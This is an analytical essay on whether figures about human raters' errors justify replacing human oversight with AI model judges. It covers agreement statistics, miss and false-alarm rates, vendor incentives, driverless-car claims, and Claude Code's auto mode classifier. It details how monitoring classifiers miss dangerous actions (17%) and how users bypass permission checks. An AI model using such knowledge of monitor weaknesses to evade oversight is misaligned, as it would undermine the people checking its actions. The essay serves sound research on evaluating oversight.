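# Developers' incentives to cite human error as a reason to automate oversight

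## The argument from human error and how people and models are compared

Oversight is the work of checking an AI system's outputs or actions, or content that people have posted, with the power to reject or correct them. Much of this work has been done by human raters, who score, label or approve items, usually many in a row. A content moderator decides whether a post stays up, a crowd worker picks the better of two chatbot answers, an examiner marks an essay, and a programmer clicks "allow" before an AI coding agent runs a command. Developers now offer model judges, which are AI models that do the rater's work, for all of these jobs. They often support the switch with figures on human raters, such as how inconsistently raters label items or how rarely they refuse anything.

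"Argument from human error" is a convenient name for the reasoning behind such figures. It has three steps:

1. People make errors on this task.
2. A model makes fewer errors on it.
3. So the model should do the overseeing.

The firms that publish the figures often also sell or run the model, but they could still be right, so the argument should be judged on its merits. Steps 1 and 2 are about error rates, while step 3 is about what an organisation should do. The advice could be bad even if both error rates were accurate. To support step 3, the argument needs at least four more premises, which usually go unstated.

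The comparator, meaning the human arrangement that the model competes against, has to be the best one the organisation could actually have. A user answering the fortieth approval prompt of the day, a lone crowd worker and a panel of specialists all count as "humans" in a headline, and a model can beat the user and lose to the panel. If it does, the error figures support a change in how people work at least as much as they support the model. (A platform with millions of posts a day cannot put a panel on each one, so "best available" is partly a question about money.)

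For human error to justify automating oversight, the reference labels (the answers counted as correct when raters and models are scored) have to be sound, because an "error" means a departure from the label. The model's errors also have to do no more harm than people's, which an error count doesn't measure. Finally, somebody has to be able to correct the model after the handover, but raters who no longer look at the items will not notice when the model starts to get them wrong.

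### Meehl, and *Noise*

Psychologists debated a version of this argument long before language models existed. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions from the same information about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996) define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people think the case over informally, sometimes discussing it with colleagues in a case conference, while the mechanical method applies an equation or another formal procedure to the data. The few studies available to Meehl in 1954 favoured the formulas.

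Later studies mostly came out the same way. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical techniques were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis), but few studies favoured the clinician. In his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and put that share at no more than 5%.

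That is strong evidence that formulas combine data at least as well as clinicians do, but weaker evidence for taking people out of a process. The data could include interviewers' ratings, so people had often made the observations that the formulas combined. The formulas were also used to make predictions, which can be checked against later events, while no later event can settle whether a post is hateful or which of two answers is more helpful. Finally, the formulas were fixed procedures whose every step a clinician could inspect, and language models mostly are not.

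The other, more recent root is *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which is about variation in judgments that ought to be identical, such as two doctors giving identical patients different diagnoses. Kahneman, a Nobel-winning psychologist, traced the idea to an experiment at an insurance company. Executives there expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, he told *Issues in Science and Technology* (2022), but the difference was closer to 50%, which nobody at the company had known.

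The book's central distinction is worth having exactly, because nearly every comparison of people with models depends on it. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same thing. Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks and three examiners give it 52, 55 and 58. Their average is 55, so they have a bias of 5 marks downwards, and the spread around 55 is the noise. The three errors are 8, 5 and 2 marks, and their squares average 31. The square of the bias is 25, the average squared distance from 55 is 6, and the two add up to the same 31. The general rule, which Kahneman gave in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, is

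average squared error = bias² + noise².

Averaging many people's judgments removes noise but not bias, so if the school uses the examiners' average mark, the 6 from noise disappears and the 25 from bias stays. Kahneman thought "the wisdom of the crowd" was a poor name because a crowd gets near the truth only when it has no bias.

Kahneman argued that an algorithm has no noise, because it gives the same answer each time it gets the same problem. With no noise to hide it, he said, an algorithm's bias is easier to see, and it is also easier to fix than a person's. When Contagious asked whether human judgment ever outperforms simple models or AI, Kahneman answered that it was "a tie at best". But in the same interview, Olivier Sibony said the book's main point was not that machines should replace all human judgment, because many important decisions lack data or involve judgment that is hard to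 code, and people on trial want a human judge. For those cases the book recommends "decision hygiene", which includes procedures such as splitting a judgment into parts and scoring each separately before forming an overall view.

Kahneman told *Issues in Science and Technology* that a fair amount of decision hygiene was speculative and still untested, which is awkward for anyone who cites *Noise* in favour of automation. The book documents how badly people can judge under ordinary arrangements. If nobody has measured how well they judge under better procedures, then nobody has compared a model with people using those procedures either. In *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, the economist Arnold Kling still concluded from the book that computers will go on taking over from humans, since reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines and "computers have the edge" at that.

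A review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the premise that algorithms have no noise. The premise holds for a program whose rules were written by hand. The book extends it to machine learning, in which the computer derives its own rules from examples, and the reviewer thinks this overlooks what makes the newer technology different. Measurements have confirmed the objection for language models. When Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. Setting the randomness in the models' output to zero made the verdicts more consistent but not identical.

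### Agreement, and agreement by luck

Researchers often have no correct answers to check raters against, so they instead measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two or more raters give the same item the same label. A firm that wants to show that its moderators are inconsistent, or that its model is as good as a moderator, will usually cite this kind of figure. The raw percentage can overstate or understate how reliable the raters are.

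In a hypothetical case, two moderators review the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 50 as breaking the rules, and they give the same verdict on 920.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A passes | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement of 92% sounds reassuring. But A and B both pass nearly everything, so they would agree most of the time even if each had flagged 50 posts by drawing lots. The chance that both flag a given post would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance that both pass it 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Together that makes 90.5% agreement from luck alone. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out. With p<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

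κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. These two moderators' agreement could have exceeded chance by up to 9.5 percentage points, but it did so by only 1.5. The top left cell of the table also shows how weak their agreement was, since B wanted to remove only 10 of the 50 posts that A wanted removed.

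Suppose a program replaces B and passes every post without reading it. It agrees with A on 950 posts, or 95%, which is three points higher than B's agreement with A, but its kappa is exactly 0.

The correction for chance also depends on how common the labels are. If A and B had each flagged 500 posts and still agreed on 920, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. So a low kappa among moderators may partly reflect that violations are rare, and does not by itself show that the moderators were careless. The correction can be large on real data. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculate in *Reliability without Validity* that "85% agreement" between a model judge and human experts on one popular test of chatbot answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. A comparison that gives kappa for the people and raw percentages for the model is therefore close to worthless.

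Even a high kappa shows only that raters agree with each other. Two moderators trained from the same mistaken handbook would often agree on the wrong answer. Their disagreements are more informative about error. If each post has a right answer, either A or B must be wrong on each of the 80 posts where they split, so their average error rate is at least 4%. Their agreement on the other 920 posts sets no upper limit on that rate, because they could both be wrong.

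### Accuracy, and which errors it counts

Accuracy is the share of items on which a rater or model matches the reference label, so it is only as reliable as the labels. If an expert panel's labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect model scores 90% against them, and a model that copies the panel's mistakes scores higher. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct answer in many tasks, so people have a built-in advantage. Models can also have an advantage if models wrote the labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided a newer version of one test set because some of its reference labels came from models in the same families as those being tested.

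Accuracy also treats every error as equal, and in oversight they seldom are. The miss rate is the share of bad items that a rater or model lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly blocks. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 posts really do break the rules, and that a moderator and a model do as follows:

| | Moderator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad posts let through | 10 | 30 |
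| Acceptable posts blocked | 60 | 10 |
| Total errors | 70 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 96% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 6.3% | 1.1% |

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are both true here. The moderator makes 70 errors and the model makes 40, but the model lets through three times as many bad posts. With these numbers, the moderator is the better overseer if a miss does more than 2.5 times the harm of a false alarm. The model is probably better for spam, but very likely worse for threats of violence or a command that deletes a company's database. An accuracy figure can't show which is better in each case. The opposite pattern is just as possible, with tired people approving bad items and the model blocking too much.

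### One rater or a panel

Suppose three raters each get 80% of posts right, make their mistakes independently, and decide by majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. So the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, it would be right about 94% of the time.

A model that is right 85% of the time is 5 points more accurate than any one of these raters and 4.6 points less accurate than the three together. A report could therefore accurately say that the model outperforms human reviewers or that they outperform it. Which comparison matters depends on whether the organisation could pay for three raters, and perhaps on whether it could pay for them only on the hard posts.

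The panel's lead depends on its raters making independent errors. If all three were always right or wrong together on some share of posts, say because the same sarcasm fooled them all, voting would add nothing on those posts. In the simplest version of this case, the panel becomes less accurate than the 85% model once that share passes about 48%. Kohli estimated that, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ten human labels carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That is a real loss, but well short of what would put the panel behind the model in the example. The estimate probably overstates people's independence slightly, because the reference label was the majority view of the same crowd, so any mistake the whole crowd shared would have counted as correct.

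Formal tests of whether a model can replace human raters mostly compare it with one rater at a time. Under *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model may replace human annotators if it does well enough against at least half of them, taken individually, with an allowance for being cheaper. The newer version from Omar and colleagues replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. Because the replaced label is chosen at random, the model is compared with a typical rater in the pool. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. These are sensible tests of whether a model can replace one rater on a panel, but passing them is little evidence of what happens when the model replaces the whole panel.

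A comparison between people and models also depends on which people were tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes researchers for often taking their human baseline from whoever is easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators, so that "human-level" means the level of that sample.

### Why asking the same model again may not help

The majority answer from three runs of a model can be more accurate than a single run, just as three raters can beat one, but this depends on whether the runs make different mistakes. If the 85% model has an independent 15% chance of error on each post in each run, the majority of three runs is right 93.9% of the time, which is better than the human panel. If it instead gets the same 150 posts wrong in every run, the majority is right 85% of the time, however many runs are used. The model's headline accuracy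 is the same in both cases, so only repeated runs can distinguish them.

Like averaging across examiners, voting across repeated runs reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistake that recurs every time, which is bias. On posts where the model leans towards the wrong answer, voting makes things slightly worse. If the model is right in 40% of runs, the majority of three is right in only 35%. Repeated voting recovers the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs on average before the majority had a 95% chance of matching the model's own verdict over 50 runs.

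A standard formula puts a number on the waste. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly the information of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ at 0 that is k, and with ρ at 1, which is the case of one model repeating the same mistakes, it is a single vote however large k gets. Using different models helps less than one would hope. Kohli took nine models from seven families, found an average correlation of 0.39, and so got about 2.2 effective votes from nine. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among three stronger models from three different companies, each more than 90% accurate. They caution that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their remedy is a small set of trusted examples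 for finding the shared mistakes, and somebody has to supply those examples. That bears on the premise about correction. Kahneman was right that an algorithm's bias is easier to repair once somebody has found it, but more runs of the same algorithm will not find it.

Consistency is different from accuracy. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would be perfectly consistent but uninformative. They found two widely used models whose judgments were almost perfectly repeatable but showed a marked preference for one position. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), one small model gave the same score in all its runs 97.3% of the time and another did so 92.3% of the time, but the more consistent model tracked human ratings less well. People can also mistake their own consistency for accuracy. Kahneman told *Issues in Science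 and Technology* that underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium, but they grow more confident over the years because they keep agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

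## What firms gain by publicizing human error, and who gains from the opposite claim

Comparing people with a model requires choosing a comparator, a metric and a set of reference labels, and a different choice can reverse the result. Many of the firms that make these choices have a financial interest in the result. Some sell the model judge, others use one to spend less on their own reviewers, and a few earn more from an AI system they sell when people interrupt it less.

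### Sellers, buyers, and firms that supply both sides

Human error is the problem that sellers of model judges offer to solve. Utopia Analytics' *Your fully personalised AI content moderation tool* promises website owners "much higher efficiency and accuracy than any human team could ever reach". Musubi, a competitor, told CNBC that its systems' error rate is ten times lower than a human moderator's, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musubi, AI content moderation startup, raises $5 million in seed funding*. Because the article was about fundraising, investors were probably part of the audience for that number. Google also promotes Musubi, on a site for startups, as "frequently outperforming human moderation teams". Musubi's product runs on Google's Gemini model, so Google presumably earns more when Musubi's customers check more posts.

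The customers gain in a different way, through saved wages and sometimes extra usage. On Utopia's site, a product manager at the sports retailer Decathlon reports that the software cut human moderation by 92.8% in the first few countries and saved the work of four full-time employees. An executive at the media group Alma credits it with halving the average publishing delay and increasing daily comments by 30%. Neither customer's numbers measure whether the decisions were right, and a filter that let more abuse through would also produce more comments.

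A company that replaces its own reviewers has usually also set the conditions in which they worked. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, ran workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in industry and civil society, and traced its failures partly to exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment in safety. Brett Levenson, who led business integrity at Facebook and now runs a moderation startup, gives a concrete example in PoweredByAI's *The Facebook insider building content moderation for the AI era* (2026). Reviewers had to memorize a 40-page policy that a machine had translated into their language, and then had about 30 seconds for each item. He puts their accuracy at "slightly better than 50%" and compares it to flipping a coin. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they also had to choose between penalties such as blocking the post and banning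 the user, and someone guessing among several answers would be right less than half the time. The figure may well be accurate for people working under those conditions, but Facebook could have changed the conditions. (Its parent company, Meta, has since made its own claims about human reviewers' mistakes.)

The third kind of firm sells the AI system that people are supposed to be checking. Waymo (2020), the driverless-taxi company, reported that in 2012 it tested a car that drove itself on the freeway but needed a person ready to take over. The drivers trusted the car too much and didn't watch the road carefully enough to take control safely. Waymo cites this "handoff problem" as an important reason for building cars with no human supervisor. Anthropic has made a similar case for letting a classifier stand in for the user's approval in Claude Code, its coding agent. Each company supplies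 both the system and whatever now checks it.

A company that sells both the agent and its judge probably has a stronger commercial reason to avoid false alarms than to avoid misses, so it has reason to accept some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Customers notice a false alarm at once because the product stops working, but they might not discover a miss for months, if at all. The company also has reason to fear misses, since a single disaster could hurt it more than years of mild annoyance, but that harm is uncertain and comes later.

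Lower liability is a less obvious gain. A person who clicks "allow" may end up sharing the blame for what follows, so a supplier that removes the person could bear more of it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Congress roughly the same thing about driverless cars, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. He argued that the companies that develop and deploy the cars "are the drivers". A platform that buys its moderation from a vendor is better off, because it can at least try to blame the vendor.

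### How accurate figures can still favour the seller

These firms can get favorable results without inventing data. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists ways that Cochrane reviewers say a sponsor's interest can affect a drug trial's results, including how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study and analyses the data, which results it reports, and what "spin" it puts on them. Most of these have a counterpart in comparisons of people with models.

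The firm first chooses the task. DIGI-TEXX's *AI vs Human Content Moderation Solutions* cites very high recall, the share of bad items caught, for "clear risk categories" such as drugs, tobacco and violent imagery. A model should do best on clear categories, but people should do well on them too. Recall also doesn't count posts that were wrongly blocked, so a program that blocked every post would have perfect recall.

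Firms have at least as much room to choose a favorable comparator. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, about a treatment for which one manufacturer had sponsored roughly two-thirds of the randomized trials, lists poorly chosen comparators among the problems critics associate with industry sponsorship. OpenWeb, which sells moderation to publishers, describes its AI moderator as "up to 95% more accurate compared to industry benchmarks". The benchmarks could be people, older software or both. If "accurate" has its ordinary meaning, any benchmark the product beats by 95% must also have been very poor. It can have been right at most about 51% of the time (100 / 1.95), because nothing can be more than 100% accurate.

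Metrics can disagree about who won. Google's page on Musubi reports F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of blocked posts that really did break the rules:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the earlier example, where a moderator and a model checked the same 1,000 posts, the model had the higher accuracy but the moderator had the higher F1 score, 0.53 compared with 0.50. The moderator's precision was 40% (40 of the 100 blocked posts were bad) and recall was 80%, while the model's precision was 67% (20 of 30) and recall was 40%. A seller could truthfully advertise whichever measure favored its product.

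Reference labels are a particular problem for Utopia's claim to beat any human team, because its software learns from the publishing decisions of each customer's own moderators. If "accuracy" means matching those decisions, the software can't be more accurate than the people who made them, so the claim needs labels from another source. Utopia Analytics itself explains in *Do your content moderators agree on their decisions?* that no model can reach 100% accuracy on labels that contradict each other. In its example, two moderators split the work equally and agree on 80% of decisions. On the other 20%, the label depends on which of them handled the post, so the best possible model matches it half the time and scores 90% overall.

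Utopia Analytics advertises accuracy of "up to 99.9%" on its product page and "up to 99.99%" in *AI vs Human Content Moderation* (2025). Both figures could be true for some customer. On a site where one comment in a thousand breaks the rules, a program that approved every comment would be 99.9% accurate.

Firms can also make a model look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a firm runs ten pilots in which its model and the moderators are equally good, and the measured gap between them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. On average, the best of the ten pilots will show the model ahead by about 4.6 points. If the firm publishes only that pilot, every number in the announcement will be accurate, even though the model is no better than the moderators.

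### Sponsored studies in medicine, and in AI

Medicine has by far the best evidence on whether paying for research affects the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual design, in which researchers group the trials in one area of treatment by who paid for them and compare the outcomes. Grouping them is fairly easy because most trial reports declare their funding.

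A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, summarized in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for harms was 1.37, but it came from four papers, and its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

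Surprisingly, the reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomized patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). The reviewers inferred an industry bias that the standard quality checks can't explain. This would fit choices made before a study begins, such as what to compare the drug with. It would also partly fit a more innocent explanation, that companies drop their weak drugs early and pay for trials of the good ones. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive" in Medical Xpress, but the reviewers rated it as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions.

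*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, as did 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both groups had industry money, so the gap between them doesn't show what independent trials would have found.

Sponsorship does not always skew data in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the independent ones. But 18 of 19 industry studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, though chance could just about explain the difference. Plausibly, a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate animal results. The same might hold for a platform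 privately testing a moderation tool before buying it. Once the platform has bought the tool and must defend the purchase publicly, it has less reason to judge the tool strictly.

AI research receives plenty of industry money, but unlike the medical research, the two papers cited here did not measure whether results favour the funder. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, and took no position on whether that does harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and neglect work without industry funding. The medical finding is a reason to expect comparisons of people with models to favour the funder to some extent, but the figure of 1.27 can't be assumed to apply to them.

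The tilt could be larger in AI than in drug trials, because a firm can rerun a test in an afternoon with a new prompt and discard the first result, and marketing pages are not peer reviewed. It could also be smaller, because outsiders can often run a public model on a public test set for a modest sum, while repeating a drug trial takes years. Outsiders cannot make this check when the relevant data are private, as moderation queues and approval logs usually are.

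### "94% of crashes"

Driverless-car companies have used the argument from human error for about a decade, long enough for others to check both the statistic and the conclusion. The statistic comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a short memo from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Investigators had examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%.

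The memo warns that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver takes a badly signed bend too fast in the rain, an investigator who can give only one reason will probably name the driver. The investigators also checked vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many internal faults. A Maine resident nevertheless sent the memo to the state legislature as evidence against vehicle safety inspections.

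The US Department of Transportation and state agencies soon dropped the warning and recast the memo as showing that 94% of serious crashes were "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, according to an Associated Press report in Transport Topics, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In the introduction to its safety report, Waymo (2017) made the milder claim that 94% of crashes "involve human error". It left the figure out of the matching passage in its 2020 report.

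In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (the agency that investigates US transport disasters), criticized the statistic that 94% of traffic crashes are due to human error as "dangerous". She said it relieved everyone except the driver of responsibility, including the department that published it. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she complained that driverless-car firms had taken it from the road safety agency's web page on automated vehicles and used it to suggest that their cars would simply fix the problem. The road safety agency removed the figure within days of her first interview. NASA's notice for her later lecture, *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), adds that automated systems are not immune to human error either.

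Trade groups still cite similar figures when they lobby. Shapiro (2026), who heads the Consumer Technology Association, argued for the SELF DRIVE Act in *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* and wrote that human error causes "over 90% of collisions". In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026) asked the Senate for a federal framework on behalf of driverless-vehicle companies and spoke of "removing human error from the equation". The industry might gain considerably from the SELF DRIVE Act. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill would set federal rules while limiting what states and cities could regulate. A House committee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026.

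Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, said that industry was resisting rules that would require cars to detect impaired drivers, although impairment plays a part in a third of fatal crashes. If so, industry is opposing a way to improve human driving, which would make it harder for driverless cars to outperform human drivers.

Even if the 94% figure had been correct, it would have been weak support for automation. People do nearly all the driving, so nearly all driving errors are theirs. Likewise, on a platform where people make every moderation decision, 100% of the wrong decisions are human error. These percentages reflect who does the work now and don't show how often a machine would fail at it.

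The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same government survey to estimate how many driverless cars might avoid. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) assumed that the cars would see perfectly and never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same choices as people. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitated drivers for 10%, so the cars would avoid about a third. To prevent the rest, engineers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

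Waymo's cars have since reduced crashes by much more than a third. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer that caused injury. Companies report even trivial scrapes to the government, while drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 in driverless operation. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

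The companies used a bad argument for a conclusion that now looks right, at least for one company's cars in the places where they drive. Comparing crashes per mile for human and automated drivers gave much stronger evidence than the 94% figure could.

### Who gains when the model looks bad

Many organisations prefer to publicize AI models' errors. The *AI Moderation Accuracy Study* by Foiwe, which sells moderation services, reports that AI alone was 88% accurate and that adding human reviewers raised accuracy to 95.6%. It concludes that people are "essential". AnnotationBox, a data-labelling firm, calls human moderators' nuanced judgment "necessary", and *Trust and safety at scale* (2026), from the outsourcing firm Foundever, refers to their "vital input".

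Foiwe's numbers need the same checks as Utopia's. Its comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement another model could have achieved at lower cost. If Foiwe's own reviewers also wrote the reference labels, the comparison favored the arrangement that includes them.

Moderators have an interest in publicizing AI's failures because they could lose their jobs to it. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), thirteen moderators described the AI they work with as unreliable. One, whom the article calls Kevin, had used an AI tool for more than a year. He said it couldn't reliably spot abuse, but he expected his employer to replace him with such tools anyway. Moderators know the work better than almost anyone, but if a tool sends them mainly the posts that are difficult for it to classify, they see many of its failures and few of the easy posts it handles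 correctly. Unions of moderators and teachers have a similar interest, since automation threatens their members' jobs and their bargaining power.

Companies that sell models also benefit from publicizing model error. In Google's account of Musubi, the startup contrasts its product with older AI, which it describes as "black-box ML models with fixed ideas of what 'harm' is". Utopia's 2025 article calls human moderators "naturally biased" but credits them with accurate decisions on complex content, and it recommends a mixture of AI and people. That advice suits Utopia, whose software needs moderators' decisions to learn from. Unitary's *Do We Still Need Humans to Moderate Online Content?* goes further and lists the ways AI classifiers fail, although Unitary sells AI moderation. That admission deserves more weight than a claim that promotes the company's product, though candour can also win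 customers.

People without an obvious product to sell have found faults in models too. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports on Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes's large comparison of models that companies offer for filtering content. The inconsistency they found undercuts the claims of sellers who promise consistent decisions, but it doesn't show that human moderators would agree with each other more often.

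### How much a motive should count

Dismissing Waymo's safety claims because Waymo made them would have been a mistake. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 170 million miles, close to the outside estimate of 81%. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* quotes Noah Goodall, an engineer who studies road safety, as saying that Waymo had "been the best of the companies doing this".

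Motive does affect how far a favourable result should move anyone. Imagine that half of the model judges on the market really are better than the moderators they would replace. A seller with a better model manages to publish a favourable comparison 95% of the time. A seller with a worse one manages it 60% of the time, by choosing the task and the comparator carefully. A favourable comparison then raises the chance that the model is better from 50% to

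0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

Suppose an outside tester would also recognize 95% of the better models, but would mistake only 10% of the worse ones for better. The same result from that tester raises the chance that the model is better to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The seller's figure is weak evidence, but it still counts slightly in the seller's favour. The same calculation applies to an outsourcing firm that reports how badly AI does alone. Either firm could make its figures more persuasive by letting someone else pick the posts, write the labels and publish the result, whatever it is.

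## Claude Code: replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. A user describes a task in plain words, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer to complete it. A wrong command can do lasting damage, such as wiping a shared database or publishing a password, so Claude Code used to ask the user to approve most edits and commands one by one. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of those decisions to a second AI model. It defended the change with an experiment in which people and the model judged the same dangerous commands. That is much better evidence than a vendor's accuracy figure alone, although Anthropic again chose the task and what the model was compared with.

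### Approval prompts and auto mode

A developer who uses Claude Code all day may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts, most of them for routine commands. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, calls "approval fatigue". Users could already avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer and the network, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needed to do. They could also turn off every prompt with a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions", but then nobody checked what the agent did.

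Auto mode is a compromise between asking the user to approve every action and asking about none. Claude Code allows some actions without a check, including reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each one. A quick first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same material at more length and makes the final decision. Both stages use the user's requests and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the user authorized this particular action. When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

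The second stage reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' work, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate on a separate set of dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic chose to accept the higher miss rate. That choice suits it commercially, but there is also a safety reason for it, because many users would probably go back to skipping the checks if the classifier blocked one harmless action in twelve.

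### From a preview to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. It opened auto mode to all users on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also contains most of the evidence discussed below, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. A 22 October update to the August post extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

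Large organisations at first had to opt in to auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default starting mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the documentation on 12 November, when Claude Code was at version 2.1.322. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode, as do unattended automated runs. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

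The new default automatically moved only users who had left their settings alone and were still answering prompts, so the case for it depends a good deal on how well those users had been reviewing. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode is almost certainly safer for those users, because its classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, while bypassing the checks misses all of them. But a start-up command that bypasses the checks overrides the new default, and users who have saved a different default get at most a one-time suggestion to switch.

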